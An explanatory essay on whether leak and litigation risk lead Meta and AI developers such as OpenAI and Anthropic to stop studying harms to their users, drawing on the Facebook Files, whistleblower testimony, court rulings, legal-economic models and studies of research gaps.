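# Whether leak risk leads AI companies to stop studying and documenting their own harms

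## Why a leaked study can discourage the next one

Technology companies study their own products and users through surveys, experiments, safety tests and analysis of usage data. A company can learn from this research that its product does harm, sometimes early enough to fix it. But the research also creates a record that can reach outsiders. A worker may leak it, a whistleblower may take it to the authorities, or a court may order the company to hand it over. Some of the industry's critics and some of its executives think this exposure gives companies a reason to stop doing this research. The worry took its present form in a dispute over Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and now extends to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

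### The Facebook Files

Frances Haugen worked at Facebook from June 2019 to May 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *2021 Facebook leak*. She gave internal documents to Congress, the US securities regulator and the press. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began the Facebook Files, a series about the documents, and in October she testified before the Senate.

The most damaging story was about teenagers on Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing app. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another presentation, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

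The survey behind the "one in three" slide measured what users believed. It asked Instagram users whether they had been through various hard experiences in the past 30 days, on the app or anywhere else. Those who said yes could then be asked whether Instagram had made the experience better, made it worse, or had no impact. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* notes that fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the follow-up on body image. So the slide's "one in three teen girls" meant one in three of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

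Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the *Journal* had picked out the worst of the 12 issues on the slide, and that on the other 11, girls who had the problem said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among those who had felt sad, 57% said it made things better and 9% said worse. Even on body image, the exception, 22% reported an improvement and 45.5% no impact. Techdirt's *APA Report Says That Media & Politicians Are Simply Wrong About Kids* counts 23 favourable or neutral results out of 24, and adds that the slide had its headline because the company saw the one bad result as a problem to solve. The suicide figures were even weaker evidence, as NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) traced them to 16 respondents out of more than 2,500.

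These objections hold against the headline but are weaker against the collection as a whole. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard discussion paper, lists 19 studies in Haugen's disclosures, some of them large. In a survey of 36,000 teenagers in the US, Britain and India, 37% of the girls said other people's posts often or very often made them feel worse about their appearance. In another survey, of 50,590 people in ten countries, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their looks with other people's on the app.

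Whatever its sample size, the research's main weakness is that it relied mostly on teenagers' own accounts of harm. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers will say their phones harm them if asked, but that her own study, which used objective measures, found little or no connection. Facebook ran at least one experiment, which hid the count of "likes" on posts. Wells and colleagues reported that users whose counts were hidden cared less about likes, but that the researchers saw no change in overall well-being. The leaked research is good evidence that many girls blamed Instagram for how they felt about their looks, but weak evidence that Instagram was the cause.

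Internal slides emphasize bad results on purpose because their readers want to know what to fix, as Raychoudhury has said. If the slides leak, the company has in effect written the case against itself. The quality of the evidence may therefore affect the incentive to do research less than one would hope.

### Leaks, discovery and privilege

A leak happens outside any legal procedure. A worker decides what to copy and who gets it, and the company may first hear of it from a reporter. Discovery is a stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, and a court can punish a party that destroys them. It requires a plaintiff with a claim, but it turns up emails and drafts that no worker would have thought to leak. New Mexico's suit against Meta, for example, revealed an email in which the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that Apple "doesn't seem to study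 any of this stuff", according to AppleInsider's *Mark Zuckerberg continues to blame Apple for Meta's problems*.

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications from discovery if they were made to obtain legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, and a company cannot make an ordinary user survey privileged just by copying in a lawyer. Privilege also does not stop a leak in practice, because a worker who is ready to break confidentiality can photograph a legal memo as easily as a slide.

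Avoiding research into harms can also expose a company to legal risk, because courts can treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge of a likely harm, as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company whose managers cancel a proposed study because they expect a bad answer comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a company that never suspected a harm, which meets neither.

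### The incentive argument

Zuckerberg wrote in a public note in October 2021 that attacks on companies that study their own effects send the message that "it's safer not to look at all" (reproduced in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*). He had an obvious interest in saying so that week, but he had also raised the matter in private. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021 he asked his senior managers whether the company should stop research on mental health harms.

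The argument is that if a company's study finds harm and the finding leaks, the public and the courts will judge the company as one that knew. A rival that never ran the study has no such document to leak. A manager deciding whether to run the next study will therefore consider the risk of a leak, and some useful studies will no longer seem worth doing. This argument depends on outsiders punishing the finding itself. If they punish only the failure to act on it, a company can protect itself by acting.

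The most direct response to exposure is to give up the study, which leaves everyone, including the company, ignorant. A company can also narrow the questions, for example by asking teenagers how long they use an app but not how they feel afterwards. Such a study looks respectable but can't find the harm. Researchers can instead do the full study without writing down the result, but then nobody can check it, and the company loses the knowledge when they leave. Or the company can write everything down and restrict who sees it, which preserves the evidence but may keep it from the engineers who could change the product. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in writing that company lawyers had barred whole studies as "risky" to know about and held up others until researchers changed them.

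### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A study costs a company $1m and has a 40% chance of finding a harm. If it finds one, an early fix is worth $10m to the company. If the finding gets out, the company loses $50m. Suppose the chance of its getting out is 10%. The expected loss from exposure is then $5m for each harm found, and the study is worth

0.4 × (10 − 5) − 1 = +$1m.

At a 20% chance the expected loss doubles to $10m and cancels the whole value of the fix:

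0.4 × (10 − 10) − 1 = −$1m.

The company is now better off skipping the study, even though the product and the harm are the same. Skipping becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure passes 15%.

A penalty for wilful blindness would change the comparison. If the harm exists and the company never studied it, there is now a 10% chance that a court imposes a $60m penalty. Skipping the study, which previously cost nothing, now costs 0.4 × 0.1 × 60 = $2.4m in expectation. Studying still loses $1m at a 20% chance of exposure, but this is the smaller loss until the chance of exposure passes 27%.

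This result depends on the example's assumptions. One is that an exposed finding costs the company $50m whether or not it fixed the harm. If fixing the harm promptly halved that cost, the study would again be worth +$1m, even with a 20% chance of exposure and no penalty. Limiting the report to a few readers could also make the study profitable again, if it brought the chance of exposure back down from 20% to 10% and the fix were still worth $10m. But if the right engineers never saw the report and the fix were worth only $6m, the company would lose $0.6m.

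The penalty also doesn't stop a company from running a study with such cautious questions that it is unlikely to find anything, though it may still satisfy a court. The calculation also leaves out users, who may gain far more from a fix than the company does.

### What theory says about choosing ignorance

Legal scholars described this pattern long before Facebook existed. The closest match is Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A person who sues over an illness caused by a chemical must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. If it does none, plaintiffs and government laboratories will rarely fill the gap, and the suit fails. If it does the research and finds a hazard, it has supplied the plaintiff's evidence. Wagner calls these outcomes "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty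 for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose testing was state of the art, but no manufacturer can rely on that defence because plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue.

Wagner's argument assumes that harms appear late and could have many causes. She concedes that it may fail when an injury appears immediately or is characteristic of a single substance. The argument also assumes that outsiders cannot get the evidence elsewhere. In an earlier model by the economist Steven Shavell, strict liability (liability regardless of care) leads firms to gather the right amount of information, but Wagner thinks the model wrongly assumes that plaintiffs have other sources. As evidence, she notes that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research at all. That fits her theory, but also the simpler explanation that firms skip tests because tests cost money and nobody demands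 them.

Teenage depression, like the illnesses Wagner had in mind, has many possible causes. Outsiders can study it somewhat more easily than the effects of an untested chemical, because they can survey teenagers without the company's help. But they don't have the company's record of what each user saw. "We can't study the active ingredient," the Oxford researcher Andrew Przybylski told Wells and colleagues.

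Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, reached a related result about firms that are liable for their employees' crimes however hard they try to prevent them. A firm's monitoring deters some crimes, but it also uncovers others, for which the state can then punish the firm. If the second effect is larger, the firm will monitor less, and harsher penalties can make matters worse. The result holds only if monitoring raises the firm's own chance of punishment. It also requires that employees' interests differ from the firm's and that the firm cannot control them without effort or expense, a condition that Arlen and Kraakman (1997) make explicit in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. Their remedy is a high penalty that is reduced for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A study of user harm is like monitoring in that it can uncover harms for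 which the firm is then punished, but a firm chooses its product's design and does not usually choose its employees' crimes.

The most formal treatment comes from Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model a firm does not know the expected harm *h* from its product but can pay to learn it. Buyers are rational, and the firm can prove to them what it has found. If the law lets the firm choose, it publishes good news and sits on bad news. Buyers grow suspicious of silence, but only somewhat, because a silent firm may simply not have looked. If the law requires disclosure, bad news comes out too, and information is worth less to the firm. Its value is then

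E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]),

the average profit when buyers know the harm, minus the profit when they must assume an average harm.

In an invented example, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It would earn $25m if buyers knew it was safe, $1m if they knew it was dangerous, and $9m if they had to assume the average. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm would earn an average of $13m with a study and $9m without one, so it will pay up to $4m for the study. Under voluntary disclosure, it can hide a bad result and earn what any silent firm earns, at most $9m, so a study is worth at least (25 − 9) / 2 = $8m. Mandatory disclosure therefore cuts the value of a study by at least half, but not to zero.

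Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society when firms are not liable for harm. The same holds under negligence, because firms in the model take proper care and so never pay. Under strict liability the two rules have the same effect, because buyers who are always compensated have no use for the information. A company that fears leaks is somewhere between the two rules, since it may keep its findings private but can't be sure they will stay private. The model therefore predicts less research as leaks become more likely, but this doesn't imply that society is worse off. In an earlier model, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell finds that voluntary disclosure leads to too much research, and he favours requiring sellers to disclose.

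The trade-off would disappear if the state could require companies to do the right research and publish it. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to specify that research. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes using the courts instead, by treating the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, without requiring proof of injury.

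## What testimony and court records show about Meta

Outsiders can compare these theories with Meta's behaviour better than with any other technology company's. Several of its researchers have testified about the years after Haugen's leak, and lawsuits have forced it to hand over emails in which executives discussed what to do about research.

### The first three months

The *Journal* published its story about teenage girls on 14 September 2021, and Zuckerberg emailed his top executives the next day. This is the email in which he complained about Apple, and The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes much of it. He wondered whether Meta should "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". This is broader than asking whether to stop the research, which is how Hughes and Swift summarise it. He thought that Meta's rivals escaped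 criticism because they studied less, and that YouTube ignored its problems on purpose while Twitter and Snap might just lack the resources. He offered no evidence for this, and The Verge points out that YouTube and Snap have both made some safety work public. The email reached court even though its subject line included the words "privileged and confidential".

Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, replied that leaks would continue. He still thought studying these issues was "the responsible thing to do", but suggested keeping to topics where the company already saw a clear correlation between a problem and the use of its products. That rule would leave out any harm nobody had yet measured. A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's safety work, set out a range of options. The mildest was to centralise the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, to better control who saw their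 work. The most drastic was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when needed.

The executives chose to centralise research and planned to announce the change just after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified to the Senate. Mosseri objected that the plan would leak and make him look as if he had hidden something, so Meta announced it before his appearance on 8 December. ETCentric's *Meta Reorganizes Research Team and Deploys ‘Few-Shot’ AI* (2021) reports that the company publicly gave better collaboration as its reason. The executives had also discussed control over access in private.

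By then, research inside the company was already moving more slowly. In November 2021, Heath reported in *Meta goes into lockdown* that 10 of the 70 talks approved for an internal research summit had gone through a second, stricter review to reduce the risk of leaks. Days before the event, Meta withdrew two talks because its legal and communications staff thought the risk was too great. One was about how researchers can cope when their employer constantly gets bad press, and the other about efforts against hate speech and bullying.

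Senior leaders also slowed the internal release of studies by the Integrity division, which works on user safety. They asked for another review of reports before researchers shared them, even in private groups. Some researchers were told to separate their opinions from what their data could support, which is good practice. Some were also told that more managers would have to approve a project before work began. Of these changes, only the added approvals affect which studies the company does, rather than who reads them and when.

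Meta also restricted access to many internal discussion groups that had been open to all staff. A new system gave the roughly 6,000 people in Integrity automatic access to that division's groups, while most other employees had to apply. Several employees pointed out that the system would not have stopped Haugen, who had worked in Integrity. A senior engineer warned that employees outside Integrity already understood safety problems poorly and would now understand them less.

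Meta told Heath that its discussions about how to share information had begun earlier in the year. Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, told staff that the company had not closed the groups in response to any specific leak. Meta might have closed some groups anyway because it had grown from 17,000 employees at the end of 2016 to more than 68,000, but that growth does not explain why the two talks disappeared.

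### Rules for sensitive topics

Meta also made the tighter review a written policy. In a letter to Zuckerberg, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) described a "Social Issues Protocol" that required research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking to undergo extra review in advance. In an internal explanation of the changes, Meta told staff that it must now balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of studying sensitive topics and groups. Meta told the *Washington Post* that it wanted research to be accurate and its findings to inform product decisions.

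Cayce Savage, the only researcher dedicated to young users of Meta's virtual-reality (VR) headsets, heard other reasons for the changes. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, she says that research leaders and the lawyer assigned to her work told her the changes would "protect" researchers if their work leaked, and that the legal team also told her the changes would "mitigate risk" to Meta. This is direct evidence that concern about leaks was one of the reasons, although it depends on her memory of conversations.

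According to a sworn declaration the senators cite, Meta also told researchers not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. Body image was the subject of the most damaging leaked slide. When researchers proposed to study such topics openly, the company refused, and the senators say its lawyers cited "regulatory concerns" and the risk to its reputation.

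### The 2025 disclosure

Six current and former Meta researchers took their complaints to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, as their lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2025) announced on 8 September. The researchers supplied sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Savage and Jason Sattizahn, who had both left Meta, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September.

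Jason Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and began leading safety research on its VR products in early 2022. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he reports that 44% of users in his first VR studies said they had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks. Among women, 23% reported verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men. Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says Meta then told him to describe such harm as an industry-wide problem and removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research.

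Sattizahn objected that the earlier results were the reason to keep asking the questions. He writes in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that a company lawyer answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it". If his account is right, Meta found a harm and then made sure its next survey would not detect it again. Only he and the lawyer can confirm the conversation, but anyone with both versions of the survey could check whether the questions were removed.

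The most serious allegation is that Meta destroyed data. During research in Germany, a mother and her older son told researchers about a younger child's use of VR. Sattizahn testified that the research found strangers demanding sex acts and nude photos from children, and that Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the events, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with American and European privacy laws, which require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

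Savage and Sattizahn reply that the mother had consented and that these laws apply only if researchers question the child directly or record details that identify the child. The dispute depends on whether anyone could have identified this child from the record. European law also covers people who can be identified indirectly, and a recording of a child's mother and brother may well make that possible. Privacy law could therefore explain why Meta would delete the recording, but not why it would delete an anonymous note of what the family said.

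Savage's evidence is mostly about studies that never took place. She was supposed to do research to support Meta's plan to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. She says the lawyers never let her do research with children under 13 and refused to let her investigate what kinds of harm children met in VR, so she read public app-store reviews instead. She also needed Facebook's information on the bullying of children there for her job, but could get it only in secret, when a researcher at Facebook gave her a thorough document and warned her to tell nobody where she got it.

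She also proposed Project Horton, a study of better ways to tell how old VR users are. Meta approved it and then dropped it, saying it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answers that the parental controls had come out before Meta approved the study, and that children often give false birth dates.

In its broader reply to the disclosure, Meta said the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, that research leaders, not lawyers, decided which studies to pursue, and that lawyers never edited results. Both witnesses agree that there was no blanket ban, but they contradict the company about the lawyers' role. Sattizahn says that, with rare exceptions, lawyers edited the results in every report he published after Haugen's disclosures.

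The company also said that it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Savage points out that this figure counts approvals, and that Horton had also been approved. Sattizahn adds that the six whistleblowers did many of the studies. The figure is good evidence that safety research continued, which neither witness denies. It does not show how many of the studies included questions about children or emotional harm, or what the lawyers changed.

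### What lawyers told researchers

Records from the lawsuits support part of the researchers' account. On 23 October 2025, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia issued its *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, which concerns four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023. In them, Meta researchers discuss lawyers' advice. Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately before ruling. In two of them, by her description, lawyers advised researchers to remove material showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. The third concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenage mental health because of the lawsuits against Meta, and the fourth a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers see.

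Williams held that attorney-client privilege did not protect these messages. The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. In the District, the exception also covers other misconduct that undermines the legal process. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so.

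Meta told Bloomberg Law (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025) that these were routine discussions between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. It did not dispute the messages' contents. The four documents are good evidence that lawyers gave such advice, but the District picked them out of everything it had received since January 2024, so they are poor evidence of how often it happened.

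Business groups sided with Meta, arguing in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that the ruling threatened ordinary advice on how to reduce the risk of lawsuits. The District's Court of Appeals declined to overturn the ruling in July 2026. According to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), the court found no "clear and indisputable" error, a test that a wrong ruling can still pass.

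In January, Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, had considered the same four documents and decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply. Berman (2026) explains why in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*. The plaintiffs had accused the lawyers of advising Meta to tamper with evidence, so Kang asked whether any evidence had gone missing. Much of the material concerned the MYST study. Meta had already handed over seven versions of the study and still had older drafts. In two of the documents, the researchers discussed a change they never made. The presentation slides did change after the lawyers suggested edits, but the earlier slides survived. Kang let Meta withhold the lawyers' advice but ordered it to produce the earlier versions so that the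 plaintiffs could compare the versions.

The two judges disagreed more about the law than about the facts. Both accepted that lawyers had proposed changes to research on teenagers. Kang's reasoning works well for a finished report, because an older draft will show what somebody cut, but less well for a study that lawyers redesign before it begins, because nobody collects the answers that the original design would have produced.

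Sattizahn's testimony raised the question again in August 2026, when four states had taken Meta to trial. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to impose a blanket ban on his testimony about Meta's lawyers. In her view, a lawyer who comments on research in progress is giving business advice, which privilege does not cover. Even when privilege does cover a message, a researcher could still describe what the report contained before the lawyer intervened. She also doubted that his VR work was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. A Los Angeles judge had already restricted his testimony in a similar case.

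If other courts follow Gonzalez Rogers, companies will be less able to hide their research by sending it through lawyers. A company that mainly wants to avoid a damaging record would then have more reason to cancel a study before it starts.

### Leaks, lawsuits and privacy law

Meta had abandoned at least one inconvenient project before Haugen leaked anything. Project Mercury, from 2019, tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. School districts suing the company say in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) that people who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the work without publishing it. Meta has said it stopped because the method was flawed.

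Meta's objection has some merit, since participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. But a flawed study of a serious question is also a reason to run a better one. The school districts are Meta's opponents, and their account relies on documents their lawyers selected. Even so, both sides agree that Meta stopped the project, and Haugen's leak cannot have been the cause.

Fear of further leaks best explains the withdrawn talks and the decision to centralise research after the leak, because the people involved gave that reason at the time. The legal advice in Williams's four documents came after the federal litigation over teenagers and social media had begun, and the lawyers said they were worried about lawsuits and government investigators. Williams's account of that advice does not mention leaks.

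Savage says that Meta must remove an account once it learns that a child under 13 is using it. Sattizahn says a research director told him that better age data would probably force the company to remove many accounts and lose their activity. A company in that position has a reason not to find out its users' ages, even if its documents never leak.

These fears are hard to separate completely because the leak helped bring about some of the lawsuits. Heath reported in November 2021 that the leaked research had already led to hearings and legal action. A lawyer's worry in 2023 about a court reading a study was therefore partly a delayed effect of the leak, though legal discovery would probably have caused some form of that worry anyway.

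Meta kept studying harm. Besides the MYST study and Sattizahn's VR surveys, the senators say that by December 2023 Meta had surveyed parents about their worries over children using generative AI. The evidence is consistent with Meta continuing its research but avoiding certain questions, especially about young children and emotional harm. It does not show how many studies Meta would have done if Haugen had never leaked anything.

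Estimating that number would require a list of the proposals that Meta refused before and after September 2021. The senators asked for part of such a list, giving Meta until 15 October 2025 to provide every application under the Social Issues Protocol that related to minors, the reasons for any refusal, and the names of those who decided. Even a full answer would cover only the years after the protocol began, and it would miss any study that a researcher never proposed because they expected the lawyers to refuse it.

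## What is known about AI companies

In March 2026 two American juries that had seen some of Meta's internal research decided against the company. On 24 March a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375m. The next day a jury in Los Angeles awarded $6m to a young woman who had sued Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube. Meta and Google said they would appeal. Commentators soon asked whether AI companies would now be safer if they did not study their users at all.

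### What the juries punished

The two cases relied on different laws, as Batt explains in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* (2026). New Mexico accused Meta of deceiving consumers by presenting its platforms as safe for children, and did not have to show that Meta had harmed any particular child. In Los Angeles, a 19-year-old known as K.G.M. said the design of Meta's and Google's platforms had addicted her and damaged her mental health. The jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the risks.

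According to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, internal research was prominent in the evidence. Jurors saw surveys by Meta staff in which a significant share of teenage Instagram users reported unwanted sexual advances. They also saw findings from a study of reduced Facebook use, apparently Project Mercury, so halting the study had not kept it out of court.

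Some people in trust and safety, the field that moderates content and protects users online, think the social media addiction verdicts against Meta punish companies for studying harm to their users. Muffett (2026), in *…all of the evidence submitted*, quotes one of them, who posts as rahaeli and once ran trust and safety at the blogging site LiveJournal. According to rahaeli, all the evidence that Meta knew of the harm was safety research meant to improve its moderation. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* that company lawyers are now learning that "ignorance is safer than inquiry". He expects companies to stop assessing risks and writing down their doubts.

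Supporters of the verdicts think the juries punished something else. DiResta argues in *Participation Trophies and Million-Dollar Verdicts* that the issue was whether Meta had told the public something far more reassuring than its own evidence supported. Rachel Lanier, one of K.G.M.'s lawyers, stresses the failure to act, and told a Senate subcommittee that executives had the research and kept building features they knew were addictive (*Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, 2026). Arturo Bejar, a former safety engineering director, testified at the trial that he had brought Zuckerberg data on harm and received no reply.

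Lanier's exhibits show that rahaeli's "all" is too strong. One, a 2012 email about YouTube, gives "viewer addiction" as a goal. Another, a 2018 analysis, shows that people who joined Facebook at 11 stayed far longer than those who joined at 20. Both are growth documents, and no safety researcher wrote them. The writer of a February 2020 Meta email calls it "just indefensible" to ban children under 13 with no way to enforce the ban. The same email mentions evidence of harm that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had shown the company, so some of Meta's knowledge came from outside. New Mexico also ran its own undercover operation. Lanier chose her exhibits to make Meta and Google look bad, but they show that a company with no safety researchers could still have lost.

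Even so, research does help plaintiffs. They can use it to show that a company's reassurances were false in a deception case, or that the company knew of the danger in a negligence case. A company can reduce the first risk without giving up any research by being more careful about what it promises. The second is harder to avoid, because a company that has found a danger must then fix it or warn people. The incentive argument depends on what happens to a company that finds a harm, publishes it and fixes it promptly, and neither trial tested that case.

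Meta's losses have since grown. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567m, bringing the state's total to $942m (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*). *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) combines a $17bn settlement with states over teenagers' mental health and a $25bn penalty for misleading users about privacy in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Legal experts expect an appeal court to reduce the $25bn penalty. That penalty has little to do with research into harm, so the $42bn total overstates what such research has cost Meta.

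### The warning to OpenAI and Anthropic

Four days after the Los Angeles verdict, Vanian (2026) wrote in the CNBC article *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in researchers who study AI's effects on users and publish their findings. He says these companies must now ask whether to keep funding the research or suppress it.

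Vanian cites Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice-president who testified in both trials. Boland said that Meta's damning internal findings seemed to contradict how it portrayed itself in public. TechDefused reports that he also said its research teams had once worked with relative freedom but apparently no longer did. According to Lanier, Boland testified in Los Angeles that Zuckerberg never called a "lockdown", a company-wide push on one priority, for user safety during Boland's 11 years at the company. Boland was well placed to observe Facebook, but his experience there is not evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic have done.

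AI companies may be easier to sue than Meta was. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects platforms from suits over what their users post, and plaintiffs got around it by challenging the platforms' design. Olson reports that legal experts think the law does not protect chatbot makers, because a chatbot writes its own replies. Batt says that by April 2026 only one court had considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and that court refused to treat it as such. Batt works for Tech Justice Law, which represented the plaintiff in that case and has filed several other suits over chatbots.

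OpenAI, Google and the companion-chatbot company Character.AI face safety and wrongful-death suits involving both children and adults, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*. A family sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Canada whose suspect had reportedly exchanged violent messages with ChatGPT. In another suit, the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, after a woman who had sought ChatGPT's advice brought an allegedly frivolous suit against the insurer. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) predicts that Nippon Life will use the strategy that worked against Meta, and that other plaintiffs will use it to defend licensed professions.

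Meta's tests of its own chatbots have also appeared in court. New Mexico's expert witness, Damon McCoy, cited tests in which the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. OpenAI and Anthropic run similar tests, and a court could order them to hand over the results.

However, plaintiffs suing chatbot companies may need internal research less than those suing Meta did. A teenager's family can rarely reconstruct everything Instagram showed her, but it may be able to recover a whole conversation with a chatbot. If the transcript shows the chatbot encouraging suicide, the family can begin its case without any company study, so giving up research would protect the company less. Studies would still matter for slower harms, such as dependence or loneliness, which no single conversation reveals.

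### What researchers have measured

If AI companies were avoiding research on user harm, there might be a gap in what they publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found such a gap. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

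Only 4% of the company papers dealt with such subjects. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and argue that the companies best placed to see these risks also have reasons to underplay them.

However, the figure for universities was only 6%. Universities do not sell chatbots, so they have little reason to fear that a study will help someone sue them. University researchers lack the companies' records of how people use the products, so the two groups may neglect the subject for different reasons. But research on deployed products may simply be harder than laboratory tests. Strauss and colleagues also missed some company work because they left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests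 and risks. Their data ends before most of the lawsuits over chatbots.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares what companies tell investors with what later goes wrong. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study uses 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm, drawn from three public databases, and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event.

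| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Disclosure depended on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They reported the incident itself in 33 cases. Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly left out the risk that people would rely too much on their chatbots or use them unsafely. But disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

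Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose harms that could cost them money and omit harms that others bear. This may not contradict the idea that legal risk makes companies hide things, because securities filings are a special case. A company can be liable for leaving a risk out, and it can include one without revealing any findings. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which a lawyer could write without commissioning any research.

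The study therefore provides little evidence about what companies investigate internally. It also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not filing with the regulator, although OpenAI was involved in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. In October 2026 Olson reported that both were preparing to go public, which would bring them under the same disclosure rules.

A better test is to compare a company's public reports with its internal data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute did this for Meta and TikTok in *Measuring Risk*, using documents from American lawsuits and the risk reports that European law requires. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their internal data. The lawsuits against AI companies could eventually allow the same comparison.

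### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four unnamed insiders say OpenAI became more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. They say this contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*, he had written in an internal message that the team was more or less acting as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI says it has only expanded the team's scope.

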